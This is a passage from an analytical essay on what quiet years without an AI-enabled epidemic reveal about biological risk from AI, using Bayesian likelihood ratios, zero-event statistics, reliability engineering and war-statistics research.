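### One rate for each explanation

If the threshold was too low, AI adds little or nothing, so the rate is the baseline of 0.3%. The best support for this view has come from studies comparing AI with the internet. When Peppin and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2024, no such study had found a clear and statistically significant advantage for AI, but the models tested are now very old. The trial with novices also supports this view, but it tested models from mid-2025, not the ones people use today.

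If safeguards worked, the rate is 0.4%, the panel's estimate with both measures in place. That estimate comes from the scenario that starts at 1.25% rather than 1.5%, but this makes little difference. The two measures removed about nine tenths of the risk that AI had added, and removing the same share of the added risk from the 1.5% rate would leave 0.42%.

A bigger problem is that the 0.4% rate assumes safeguards that may be better than the real ones. The panel assumed that every leading model would be closed, so nobody could download it and strip out its protections. In reality, people can download capable models, so the rate under this explanation could be higher than 0.4%. But if it were much higher, it would be hard to say that the safeguards had worked.

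If the danger is latent, the rate is 0.3% until the missing condition is met. A danger could stay latent because, in Righetti's multiplication, raising one factor makes little difference while another is close to zero. AI might teach millions of people to make a virus, but there will be few attacks if hardly any of them want to make one. Righetti found that raising both ability and motive has a far greater effect than raising either alone. An increase in motive could therefore reveal a danger that AI had created years earlier.

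If the explanation is that too little time has passed, the rate is already 1.5% a year. The expected number of events in eighteen months is then 0.0225 and the chance of seeing none is 97.8%, so even someone who believes the danger is fully present should be surprised if anything has happened yet.

The 1.5% is also a forecast for 2028, two years or more after the capability appeared. Attackers need time to prepare, so even if the experts were right about 2028, the rate in 2025 and 2026 would have been lower. Applying 1.5% to the whole quiet period therefore overstates how strongly the silence counts against the danger.

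### What the quiet does to the probabilities

After T quiet years, the formula used for the dog gives a likelihood ratio of exp(0.012 × T) in favor of an annual rate of 0.3% over one of 1.5%. The ratio is 1.012 after one year, 1.018 after eighteen months (counting from April 2025), and 1.13 after ten years.

With four explanations, probabilities are easier to work with than odds. The new probability of each explanation is its prior times the chance of silence under it, divided by the sum of these products for all four. Suppose each explanation starts at 25%. After eighteen quiet months, the products are 0.2489 for "threshold too low", 0.2485 for "safeguards worked", 0.2489 for "latent danger" and 0.2444 for "too little time". They add up to 0.9907, so the new probability that too little time has passed is 0.2444 divided by 0.9907, or 24.7%.

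| Quiet period | Likelihood ratio, 0.3% over 1.5% | Threshold too low | Safeguards worked | Latent danger | Too little time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 1 year | 1.012 | 25.1% | 25.1% | 25.1% | 24.8% |
| 18 months | 1.018 | 25.1% | 25.1% | 25.1% | 24.7% |
| 10 years | 1.13 | 25.8% | 25.5% | 25.8% | 22.9% |
| 100 years | 3.3 | 31% | 28% | 31% | 9% |

Someone who initially put the chance that the threshold was too low at 25% should now put it at 25.1%, and at 25.8% after ten quiet years. These changes are too small to affect any reasonable decision.

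The bottom row only shows how slowly the numbers change. Nobody expects the rate to stay constant for a hundred years, or today's models to still be the relevant ones. But even if everything did stay the same for a century, there would still be a 9% chance that the high rate was correct.

Equal priors arguably disadvantage the argument from silence, because three of the four explanations treat the danger as real. For a more favourable comparison, suppose someone has ruled out safeguards and latent danger and is split evenly between "threshold too low" and "too little time". Eighteen quiet months would raise the probability of "threshold too low" from 50% to 50.4%, and ten quiet years would raise it to 53%.

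### Why silence cannot separate the other three

A family moves into a house in spring, and the basement stays dry all summer. The walls may be sound, they may leak while a pump removes the water, or they may leak with no pump but it hasn't rained hard yet. The floor would be dry in all three cases, so another dry week tells the family almost nothing about which is true. They will find out if they turn off the pump or if there is a storm.

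Quiet years barely distinguish between "threshold too low", "safeguards worked" and "latent danger". The probability that "too little time" loses goes to these three almost in proportion to what they already had. In the table, "threshold too low" and "latent danger" each gain 0.8 points after ten quiet years. Someone who becomes more confident after quiet years that there is no danger should therefore become equally more confident that there is a danger which depends on a condition that hasn't yet been met.

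The likelihood ratio between "threshold too low" and "latent danger" is 1, because the rate is 0.3% under both. Even a thousand quiet years would not change the odds between them, as long as the missing condition stayed missing.

Quiet years can separate "threshold too low" from "safeguards worked" only in theory. If the annual rates are 0.3% under the first explanation and 0.4% under the second, the likelihood ratio in favor of the first is 1.0015 after eighteen months, 1.01 after ten years and 1.11 after a century. Nobody knows either rate well enough for these ratios to mean anything. If the true rates were 0.4% without added danger and 0.35% with good safeguards, quiet years would favor "safeguards worked" instead.

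The two explanations would be hard to tell apart even if the safeguards were weaker. If the real safeguards removed only half of the risk that AI adds, the rate would be about 0.8% instead of 0.4%, and ten quiet years would favour "threshold too low" by a factor of 1.05, which is close to no evidence.

Quiet years would start to count as evidence against latent danger once its missing condition was met. Suppose this happens halfway through a quiet decade and raises the rate from 0.3% to 1.5% a year. The last five years then give a likelihood ratio of exp(0.012 × 5), or 1.06, against latent danger, and the first five contribute nothing. Quiet years before the condition is met are therefore no reason to expect the quiet to continue afterward.

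Removing the safeguards would leave the rate at about 0.3% if the threshold was too low, but would raise it to between 1.25% and 1.5% if the safeguards worked. As with the muzzled dog, the quiet years give us almost no reason to prefer one explanation to the other.

### Using other rates and other priors

Righetti's rates lead to the same conclusion. He gives no figure for a world with safeguards, so we again assume that safeguards remove nine tenths of the added risk, which lowers his 1.05% to about 0.25%. With 0.15% for "threshold too low" and "latent danger", and equal priors as before, the results are as follows.

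| Quiet period | Threshold too low | Safeguards worked | Latent danger | Too little time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 25.1% | 25.1% | 25.1% | 24.8% |
| 10 years | 25.6% | 25.4% | 25.6% | 23.4% |
| 100 years | 30% | 27% | 30% | 12% |

The silence is slightly weaker evidence in Righetti's model than in the panel's estimates, because AI adds 0.9 percentage points in the model and 1.2 in the estimates. With his reviewers' figures, AI adds only 0.5, and the ratio for the low rate over the high one is 1.008 after eighteen months and 1.05 after ten years.

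Righetti also counts smaller epidemics than the panel does but leaves out those caused by accidents or governments, so his rates need their own record of quiet years. An accident that killed 200,000 people would end the quiet period for the panel's rates, but not for his. So far, nobody has reported an AI-enabled event of either kind.

His elevated rate also applies to a capability that nobody has demonstrated. The trial with novices tested separate laboratory tasks over eight weeks, while Righetti's would have people make a whole virus over three months, so the novice trial doesn't prove that today's models would fail his test. But if they would fail it, his 1.05% would not apply to the past eighteen months, and those quiet months would not be evidence against it.

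Priors matter far more than the choice between these studies. For example, a sceptic and a pessimist might both accept the panel's rates but start from different priors. The sceptic gives 70% to "threshold too low" and 10% to each of the other explanations, while the pessimist gives 70% to "too little time" and 10% to each of the others.

| Quiet period | Sceptic: threshold too low | Sceptic: too little time | Pessimist: threshold too low | Pessimist: too little time |
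|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 10% | 10% | 70% |
| 18 months | 70.1% | 9.8% | 10.1% | 69.6% |
| 10 years | 70.9% | 9.0% | 10.9% | 67.5% |
| 100 years | 76% | 3% | 20% | 42% |

The quiet since 2025 has not narrowed the disagreement between these two people about whether the threshold was too low. Both have moved by about a tenth of a percentage point in the same direction, and ten more years of quiet would leave their disagreement nearly the same. Anyone who has moved from the pessimist's position to the sceptic's since 2025 must have relied on other evidence, such as the trial with novices, or made a mistake.

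The result does change if we use a much higher rate. At the top of Righetti's interval, the yearly risk with AI is 12.75%. Eighteen quiet months favour his baseline over this rate by a factor of 1.22, and ten quiet years favour it by a factor of 3.9. Starting from 25%, the probability of "too little time" would fall to 21% after eighteen months and to 8% after ten years. The quiet is therefore evidence against the highest estimates, but almost none against the central ones.

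## Updating when the rate itself is unknown

The comparisons so far used stated rates, such as 0.3% and 1.5% a year. But experts' estimates of these rates differ by factors of a hundred or more, so we also need to know what someone who trusts none of them can learn from the quiet years.

### The rule of three

Suppose a surgeon has performed a new operation 100 times and no patient has died. The true death rate may still be above zero, and we can ask how high it could be before 100 operations without a death would be surprising.

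The chance of T quiet years, exp(−rT), falls to 5% when rT equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. So if the rate r were higher than 3/T, the chance of a silence this long would be below 5%. Statisticians call 3/T the 95% upper bound on the rate, and they call the shortcut the rule of three. For n separate trials the bound is 3/n, so a surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can rule out a death rate above 3% at the same confidence level. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to doctors for any n above 30, because surgeons were claiming that nobody had died in their series of keyhole operations.

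For eighteen quiet months, 3/T is 3 divided by 1.5, or two a year. The quiet since April 2025 therefore excludes only rates above two large epidemics a year, and nobody had predicted rates that high. It would take about 24 quiet years to exclude a rate of 12.75% a year, the top of Righetti's interval, and 200 to exclude 1.5% a year.

The bound means that a rate above two a year would make eighteen months without an epidemic unusual, not that there is a 95% chance the rate is below two. It is also a poor best guess of the rate, for which Quigley, Revie and Dawson propose 2/(5n) in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*. Their formula would put the surgeon's death rate at 0.4%. The equivalent for eighteen months is 0.27 epidemics a year, which is still about eighteen times the 1.5% that the experts feared. Eighteen months is too short to produce a sensible estimate without other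 information.

### Putting a prior on the rate

Bayes' rule lets us include that other information. Instead of choosing one rate, we spread our belief over many possible rates and let the silence shift it. The most convenient way to do this is with a gamma distribution, which has two settings, a and b. We can think of them as an imaginary record of a events in b years, so the average rate is a/b. The belief attached to each rate r is proportional to

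rᵃ⁻¹ × exp(−br)

To set up a gamma prior, an analyst chooses an average rate, say 1.5% a year, and a shape parameter, a, which reflects how firmly they hold that view. A large a concentrates belief near the average, while a small one puts most of it on very low rates and the rest in a long tail of high ones. The second parameter, b, is a divided by the average, so if a is 0.5, b is 0.5/0.015, or about 33 years.

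Now suppose T years pass without an event. Bayes' rule multiplies the belief in each rate by the chance of silence at that rate:

rᵃ⁻¹ × exp(−br) × exp(−rT) = rᵃ⁻¹ × exp(−(b + T)r)

This is another gamma distribution with the same a, but with b + T in place of b. The quiet years only add T years to the imaginary record, so the new average is a/(b + T).

| Shape a | b, in years | Average at the start | After 18 quiet months | After 10 quiet years | After 100 quiet years |
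|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 333 | 1.5% | 1.49% | 1.46% | 1.15% |
| 1 | 67 | 1.5% | 1.47% | 1.30% | 0.60% |
| 0.5 | 33 | 1.5% | 1.44% | 1.15% | 0.38% |
| 0.1 | 7 | 1.5% | 1.22% | 0.60% | 0.09% |

All four people in the table start with the same average estimate, but the less sure they are of it, the faster they lower it as quiet years pass. After ten years, the person with a shape of 5 has hardly changed the estimate, while the person with a shape of 0.1 has cut it by more than half.

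An epidemic would change the estimate much more than a quiet year does, because it adds one to the shape parameter a. After ten quiet years, an epidemic would raise the estimate of the person with a shape of 0.5 from 1.15% to 3.5%, which is higher than it was before the quiet years. The estimate of the person with a shape of 5 would rise only from 1.46% to 1.75%.

### Neutral priors

Many people find choosing a and b subjective and would rather use a prior that assumes nothing. Statisticians regard several priors as neutral, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, by Winkler, Smith and Fryback, shows that these give different results when the count is zero. In the paper's example, radiologists give a new contrast agent to 167 patients and none has a serious reaction. If every possible risk is equally likely at the start, the 95% upper limit on the risk is 1.8%, almost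 the same as the rule of three gives. Other neutral priors give lower limits, and the limit approaches zero as the prior approaches the most extreme of them. In many problems the data soon outweigh the choice of prior, but here there are no events to do so.

The same thing happens with rates. We can make a gamma prior nearly neutral by setting b close to zero, as if the imaginary record had no length, but we still have to choose a.

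| Shape of the neutral prior | Average rate after 18 quiet months | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 a year | 2.0 a year |
| 0.5 | 0.33 a year | 1.3 a year |
| 0.1 | 0.07 a year | 0.39 a year |

The averages differ tenfold, although all three people observed the same quiet period. Even the lowest is more than four times the elevated rate of 1.5%. These priors aren't really neutral, because they give substantial weight to the possibility that terrorists cause several large epidemics a year. Winkler and colleagues make a similar complaint about the usual neutral priors for a proportion, which put half their probability on risks above 50%.

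They advise starting from what we already know. The old contrast agent caused a reaction in 0.15% of patients, so they assume that the new one's risk averages 0.15%, with a 95% chance that it is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the average falls to 0.022% and the upper limit falls to 0.11%, a sixteenth of the limit from the rule of three.

Winkler and colleagues also warn against choosing a high estimate of an unknown rate to be safe. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Her chance of having the disorder depended on how often the test gave false positives, and so far it had given none. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in 13,000 for the false-positive rate, which would mean that Casey had only a 1.8% chance of having the disorder.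 With an informed prior, the expected false-positive rate was 1 in 14,000 and her chance was 5.3%, so using the upper limit would have greatly understated her risk.

People can make the same mistake with quiet years by taking the cautious upper bound, two epidemics a year, as the rate to expect if the capability is dangerous. Eighteen quiet months would then favour the 0.3% rate by 20 to 1, which would seem to nearly disprove the danger. With the experts' 1.5% as the expected rate, the ratio is only 1.018 to 1, so exaggerating the danger makes the quiet months look like much stronger evidence against it.

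### What safety engineers learned

Engineers faced this problem decades ago with aircraft control software. Regulators wanted less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how much evidence a perfect test record could provide that software met this standard.

If the prior treats all failure rates as equally likely, then after T hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another t hours without one is T/(T + t). When t equals T, this is one half, so a system that has run for a thousand hours without failing has an even chance of running for a thousand more. Even this result assumes that neither the system nor the conditions of its use will change.

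By the same formula, eighteen quiet months give an even chance of eighteen more, and we could be 95% sure of only the next 29 days. But a gamma prior with a mean of 1.5% a year and a shape of 1 gives a 98% chance of another eighteen quiet months. Nearly all of the difference comes from what people believed before the quiet began.

Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this with a system that must have a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failing. Suppose it passes a thousand-hour test. In one of their examples, the tester can then conclude that it meets the requirement only if they had already put that chance at 46% before the test. The thousand hours without failure raised the estimate by just four percentage points.

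Testing many copies at once shortens the wait for a failure, but not always enough to be practical. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Waiting for a single failure would take more than a million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000.

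Self-driving cars are a more familiar case. In *Driving to Safety*, a study for the think tank RAND, Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone couldn't show that such cars were safe enough before they went on sale. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no worse. This is the rule of three, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

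A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, asks why testing should be limited to a hundred cars. A hundred cars would need 400 years to drive 8.8 billion miles, one of RAND's larger targets, but 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could do it in 14. We can't speed up the collection of evidence about epidemics in this way, because we have only one world to observe.

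### Taking the least favourable prior

People who assess safety usually know something in advance, but too little to specify a complete prior. An engineer might be 90% confident that a self-driving car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, but have no view on how to divide the other 10%. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference, which selects, from all the priors that fit the engineer's partial belief, the one that gives the least support to the claim of safety.

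If there have been no failures, the least favourable prior puts 90% probability on the car being exactly a hundred times safer than a human, the worst rate that still meets the goal. It puts the other 10% on the car being barely worse than a human, because a much worse car would be less likely to have a clean record. The engineer starts with odds of 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1, so the clean record only needs to provide a likelihood ratio of 19/9, or about 2.1. This takes 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. An engineer who starts with only 10% confidence needs a ratio of 171, which takes 476 million miles.

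The same method works for epidemics. Suppose someone is 90% confident that the yearly rate is 0.3% or less and wants to claim that it is no higher than 1.5%. The least favourable prior puts 90% on exactly 0.3% and 10% just above 1.5%. Eighteen quiet months raise confidence in the claim from 90% to 90.2%. If confidence starts at 10%, it rises to 10.2%. For this claim, the simple comparison between two fixed rates is therefore what we get by assuming as little as possible about the rates in between.

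Zhao and colleagues show that no amount of clean driving supports a rate below the one the engineer had prior reason to believe in. Likewise, someone whose only prior belief concerns a rate of 0.3% can never use quiet years to show that the rate is 0.1%.

Their results on new versions are even more relevant to AI. Suppose the company updates the car's software after those 69 million miles. If the engineer is certain that the new version is at least as safe, the old miles count in full. If she is 99% sure, the new version needs about 19 million more miles without a death. If she is 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, which is more than the original car needed, because her strong belief was about the original design. If she is 10% sure or less, the method provides no support for the new version.

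New AI models are usually more capable than the ones they replace. It would be hard to be 99% sure that each new model is no more dangerous than the last, so quiet years with older models are weak evidence about how dangerous the current ones are.

Littlewood and Strigini considered a related argument, that a method of building software must be reliable because it has always worked before. If we start out knowing nothing and the method has succeeded n times out of n, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). By the same reasoning, if three earlier warning thresholds had all proved too low, the chance that the next one is also too low would be 4/5. That would leave a one-in-five chance that the next warning is correct, which is too high to ignore. The real chance that it is correct could be higher, because the formula assumes that every threshold resembles the others, and people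 set the later ones for more dangerous capabilities.

### When quiet years are not separate tests

Ten people who each toss a coin give us ten pieces of evidence about coins, but if one person tosses a coin and the other nine copy down the result, we have only one piece.

Much of the exposure to biological misuse is like the second case. Thousands of people may have access to a capable model, but they face the same safeguards, order from the same DNA suppliers and get stuck on the same laboratory steps. If one of these obstacles stops everybody, a year in which 10,000 people fail to cause an epidemic is weaker evidence than 10,000 independent failures would be, and may show only that the obstacle was still there.

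Suppose an epidemic is possible only in decades when some shared obstacle has gone, and that one decade in ten is like this. The rate is 15% a year in those decades and zero in the others, so the long-run average is still 1.5%. The chance of ten quiet years is then 92%, compared with 86% at a steady 1.5%, because most decades are safe. The likelihood ratio in favour of a steady 0.3% falls from about 1.13 to about 1.05, so clustering removes more than half of the evidence for the lower rate.

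In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) consider an assessor who is 75% confident that an emergency system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and who wants to show that it fails no more than once in 10,000. If each demand is an independent test, every success makes the assessor more confident. But if the assessor has even a small suspicion that failures come in runs, a long enough series of successes makes the assessor less confident.

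This happens because a very long perfect record can itself be a reason for suspicion. A system that fails on average once in 100,000 demands has only a 0.005% chance of surviving a million. A less reliable system could survive them easily if they all came during one of its good spells. After a million successes, the assessor should suspect that the tests were too easy or that nobody noticed the failures. Faster computers have made very long tests practical, but, as Littlewood and Strigini observed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), doubts about the testing equipment then matter more. In biology, an extremely long quiet period might likewise mean that nobody had seriously tried to cause harm, in which case the danger would be latent.

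### A hypothesis too vague to test

The gamma prior can mislead anyone comparing explanations. Suppose the person who thinks too little time has passed expects a rate of 1.5% but thinks it could be much lower or higher. We represent her view with a gamma distribution with a shape of 0.5. Her opponent says that the rate is 0.3%. How strongly can quiet years favour his view over hers?

To find the chance of silence on her view, we average exp(−rT) over all the rates she considers possible. For a gamma distribution this comes to (b/(b + T))ᵃ, which here is 1/√(1 + 0.03T). The likelihood ratio in his favour is therefore

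exp(−0.003T) × √(1 + 0.03T)

The table compares this with two versions of her view that are more definite, one in which the rate is exactly 1.5% and one in which it is equally likely to be anywhere between 1% and 2%.

| Quiet years | Ratio for 0.3% over exactly 1.5% | Ratio for 0.3% over 1% to 2% | Ratio for 0.3% over the vague view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.018 | 1.018 | 1.018 |
| 10 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.11 |
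| 50 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 133 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| 500 | 403 | 167 | 0.9 |

The three versions are impossible to tell apart after eighteen months, but they diverge later. The ratio against either definite version keeps growing as long as the quiet lasts. The ratio against the vague version peaks at 1.5 around year 133 and then shrinks, and after about 440 quiet years the evidence starts to favour her.

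The reason is that she gave about a 35% probability to rates below 0.3% from the start, and each quiet year raises that probability. By year 133 her average rate has fallen to 0.3%, the same as her opponent's. After that she expects fewer epidemics than he does, so each further quiet year supports her view over his.

She has reasonably lowered her estimate of the danger to a fifth of what it was because of the quiet years. The problem is that she still calls her view "the rate is elevated", even when she and her opponent expect the same number of epidemics. Quiet years can change her estimate of the rate without doing much to settle which of them was right.

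Published estimates can have this problem too. Righetti's interval for the risk with AI starts at 0.15%, which is below the experts' baseline. If "elevated" means any value in that interval, it is very hard to disprove the claim that risk is elevated with quiet years.

The 1% to 2% version avoids the trap because it has a floor. If the rate is at least 1%, each quiet year lowers the odds of this version against a 0.3% rate by at least 0.7%. People who think that too little time has passed should therefore state, before the count begins, the lowest rate they would still call elevated. Those who think the threshold was too low should likewise state the highest rate they would still call harmless, or they could go on calling the capability harmless at almost any rate. If the two ranges overlap, the two sides' estimates can move towards the same rate as quiet years accumulate, while they still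 disagree about whether that rate is elevated or harmless.

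## Allowing for rare events that cause most of the harm

The calculations so far counted events but ignored their size. An epidemic that kills 100,000 people and one that kills 10 million would both end the quiet period, but the second would do a hundred times as much harm. If a few enormous events do most of the harm, years without one may be weak evidence about how much harm to expect.

### Heavy tails and power laws

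Statisticians say that the death tolls of wars and terrorist attacks have a heavy tail, meaning that the largest can kill thousands of times as many people as a typical one. Height varies much less. The tallest man on record stood 2.72 metres, only about 1.6 times the average, so no single person can noticeably change the average height of a country.

The best-known heavy-tailed pattern is the power law. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, imagines a United States where heights follow a power law and average 1.7 metres. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone who measured these people in random order would measure many tiny people before reaching a giant, and until then would conclude that the average was far below 1.7 metres.

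Under a power law with exponent α, the probability of an event of size x is proportional to x^(−α) for every x above some minimum. The number of events of size x *or larger*, which is usually easier to think about, is proportional to x^(−(α − 1)). Each tenfold increase in size therefore divides that number by the same factor, 10^(α − 1), whether the increase is from 10 deaths to 100 or from 10,000 to 100,000. The table starts with 1,000 events that kill at least ten people and uses two exponents, one from a study of wars between states (1.53) and one from a study of terrorism (2.4).

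| Deaths | Events at least this large, exponent 1.53 | Events at least this large, exponent 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 295 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 87 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 26 | 0.06 |
| 100,000 | 7.6 | 0.0025 |

A lower exponent means a heavier tail. If the exponent is 2 or less, the distribution has no finite average. The average of the recorded events tends to rise as we record more of them, because eventually one is larger than all the earlier ones combined.

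Real disasters do have a maximum size. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) points out that a war can't kill more people than are alive, which was 7.2 billion at the time. But this limit is so far above the size of most wars that it helps very little. Suppose Clauset's power law, with its exponent of 1.53, held from its starting point of 7,061 deaths up to 7.2 billion. Only 1.6% of wars in that range would be larger than the Second World War, but they would account for 94% of the expected deaths. No war that large has ever happened, so an average of past wars would leave out nearly all of the expected harm. The law probably doesn't hold for wars that large, but nobody can tell from the historical record.

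### Deaths that don't show up in quiet years

The expected number of deaths a year is the yearly probability of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill. Righetti, whose model supplied one set of rates for biological attacks, also estimated the deaths. He thinks an epidemic started by a lone attacker or a very small group would kill about 2.5 million people, with a 90% range from 100,000 to 10 million. For the world in which AI has passed his two tests, he arrives at 14,000 expected deaths a year, compared with 2,000 without AI. (Multiplying 1.05% by 2.5 million gives about 26,000. His figure is lower because it is the middle result of his simulations, which need not equal the product of his central estimates.)

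At a rate of 1.05% a year, about 99 years in 100 would pass without such an epidemic, even though the expected toll from this threat is 14,000 deaths a year. Averaging the deaths over a decade would give an estimate of zero 90% of the time. In most of the other decades, a single epidemic of 2.5 million deaths would raise the average to 250,000 a year, which is far too high. Such averages are accurate over thousands of years, but over any period we are likely to live through, they are usually much too low and occasionally much too high.

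Someone who thinks Righetti's two worlds are equally likely would expect 8,000 deaths a year. Eighteen quiet months should lower that estimate to about 7,960, and ten quiet years to about 7,730.

We also can't learn from quiet years how deadly an epidemic would be. If AI could also help people discover new dangerous viruses, Righetti's estimate would rise to 50,000 expected deaths a year, with a range from 3,000 to nearly a million. Two people might agree that the rate of epidemics is 1% a year while one expects an epidemic to kill 100,000 people and the other expects 10 million. After fifty quiet years, they would still disagree a hundredfold about the harm, because quiet years are evidence only about how often epidemics happen.

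### The long peace

People have argued for decades about a similar quiet period, the years since 1945, in which there have been few large wars. Supporters of the "long peace" say something has made such wars less likely, perhaps nuclear weapons, trade or democracy, while critics say we may just have been lucky. Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, tested whether luck alone could explain the shortage.

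Clauset started from a model by Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist who studied war in the 1940s. In the model, wars begin at a constant average rate, and their sizes follow a power law that doesn't change over time. Clauset compared the model with 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Battle deaths ranged from 1,000, the minimum for inclusion, to 16.6 million in the Second World War. A new war began every 1.91 years on average.

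The sizes of the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths looked like random draws from a power law with a best-fitting exponent of 1.53, give or take 0.07. The gaps between wars were also consistent with wars starting at a constant rate.

Clauset then looked at the largest quarter of the wars, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths. There were 19 of them from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, including ten between 1914 and 1939. From 1940 to 2003 there were five, or one every 12.8 years. To find out how surprising this was, he simulated histories in which every war had the same chance of being large. He kept the dates of all 95 wars but drew each war's size at random from the real sizes. Of these histories, 62% had a 64-year stretch with five or fewer large wars, and 11% had a period as violent as 1914 to 1939.

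The 62% is the chance of finding such a peaceful stretch *somewhere* in the 181 years. If large wars had begun at a constant rate throughout, the chance of five or fewer in a particular 64 years, chosen in advance, would be only about 15%. Which figure is fairer depends on whether people had a good reason to pick 1940 before they saw how few wars followed. They had some reason, since the Second World War changed a great deal, but they also noticed the peace partly because it followed so much violence.

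Clauset also asked how long the peace would have to last to rule out luck by the usual statistical standard, which here means that 95% of the simulated histories contain more large wars than the real one. He extended the simulations beyond 2003 and assumed that real large wars would continue at one every 12.8 years. On that assumption, it would take another 100 to 140 years. Even with no large wars at all after 2003, it would take only a few decades less. (There has been at least one since, because Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.) In a Nautilus interview, *Here's Why Our Postwar "Long Peace" Is Fragile*, Clauset said that a model with more information, such as where wars were fought and why, might shorten the wait.

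### Why 100 years is not the time it takes to learn something

Clauset used a significance test, which measures how surprising the data would be if nothing had changed. A likelihood ratio instead measures how much better another explanation would fit the data, and it can shift our beliefs long before a test reaches significance.

Suppose one person thinks large wars began at a constant rate of one every 7.5 years from 1823 to 2003. Another thinks the rate was one every 6.2 years until 1939 and one every 12.8 years afterwards. The record favours the second view by about 3.3 to 1. A fair ratio would be lower, because the second person's rates were chosen to fit the record, which gives the highest ratio possible for a single change in 1940. Even so, someone who started out undecided could reasonably end up thinking a change somewhat more likely than not. Thirty more years without a large war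 would then favour a rate of one every 12.8 years over one every 7.5 by a further 5 to 1.

The long peace can count as evidence before 100 to 140 years have passed, and that figure shouldn't be applied directly to AI. But learning from quiet years is slow in both cases. Clauset had 95 wars to study, 24 of them large, and the evidence for a change was still weak after 64 years. For AI-enabled epidemics, we have about eighteen months of observation and no events to study.

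Clauset's result leaves room for some drop in the risk of large wars, but a dramatic drop would have shown up by now. He accepts that alliances, trade and democracy seem to make war less likely, but says that efforts to prevent large wars "have not yet changed the observed statistics enough to tell if they are working". Similarly, the record of harm so far can't tell us whether safeguards on AI models are working, so the best evidence comes from studying the safeguards themselves.

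He also used the model to estimate how long it would take for a war to kill a billion people in battle. The median wait was 1,339 years, though he warned against treating this as a prediction. He concluded that the pattern of war must have been different in the distant past, because human history is long enough that today's pattern would probably have produced such a war already. This argument from silence is poor because the world had fewer than a billion people until about 1800. Such a war was impossible before then, so its absence is no evidence about the pattern of war.

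### The evidence that something did change

The statistician Nils Lid Hjort published the first detailed reply in a University of Oslo blog post in January 2018, after Clauset had lectured on his findings in Oslo and a month before his paper appeared. Hjort searched the same 51 largest wars for the date at which their sizes changed most clearly. That date was 7 February 1965, early in the Vietnam War. The exponent was 1.45 for the 37 wars up to then and 1.93 for the 14 later ones, so the tail had become much lighter. If the underlying distribution had not changed, there would have been a 0.7% chance of such a large difference.

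That 0.7% overstates the evidence, because Hjort had already searched for the date with the clearest difference. He also ran a check that didn't assume any date. Its basic version found no significant change, and a version designed to detect this kind of change gave a probability of 6%. His colleague Céline Cunen told the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) that the 1965 date was not "bomb-proof".

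The full reply, *Statistical sightings of better angels* (Cunen, Hjort and Nygård, 2020), modelled the sizes of all 95 wars instead of only the largest, and allowed for uncertainty about when the change came. The most likely date moved to 1950, the start of the Korean War. Hjort told Apollon, the university's research magazine, that the change could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War, but that the difference in deaths before and after was clear. *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and MacKay, 2020) used another method built for heavy-tailed data and also found signs of a change around 1950.

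Both sides could be right. Clauset mostly asked whether there had been unusually few large wars, and he had only 24 to count. Cunen and colleagues asked whether wars had become smaller, and they could use every war on the list. The smaller wars gave them more evidence, but only if the same process produces both small and large wars. Clauset has doubts about this, because wars with fewer than 7,061 deaths don't fit his power law.

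They also disagree about what to count. When Hjort divided battle deaths by the world's population, he found a clear decline. Clauset objects that this assumes a war in Yemen would become more violent if Canada's population doubled. Population has grown so much in 200 years that almost anything divided by it appears to fall. Measuring AI misuse per user will have the same problem. If the number of users doubles and attacks stay constant, attacks per user halve even though the public is no safer.

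The gaps between wars can have heavy tails too. In *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval*, Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues (2023) measured 2,369 gaps between successive armed conflicts involving the same two states. The gaps followed a power law with an exponent of about 1.3, over a range from 250 days to about 55 years. If that law had no upper limit, two states that had been at peace for any length of time would have an 81% chance of staying at peace for as long again. A constant rate of conflict wouldn't produce this pattern, but it could arise if some pairs of states were much more prone to fight than others. Clauset's worldwide count hides these differences because it mixes all the pairs together. A quiet period is therefore more informative about the future if we know who might have acted during it, such as whether two states at peace for ten years are old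 enemies or have no quarrel.

### When small events help

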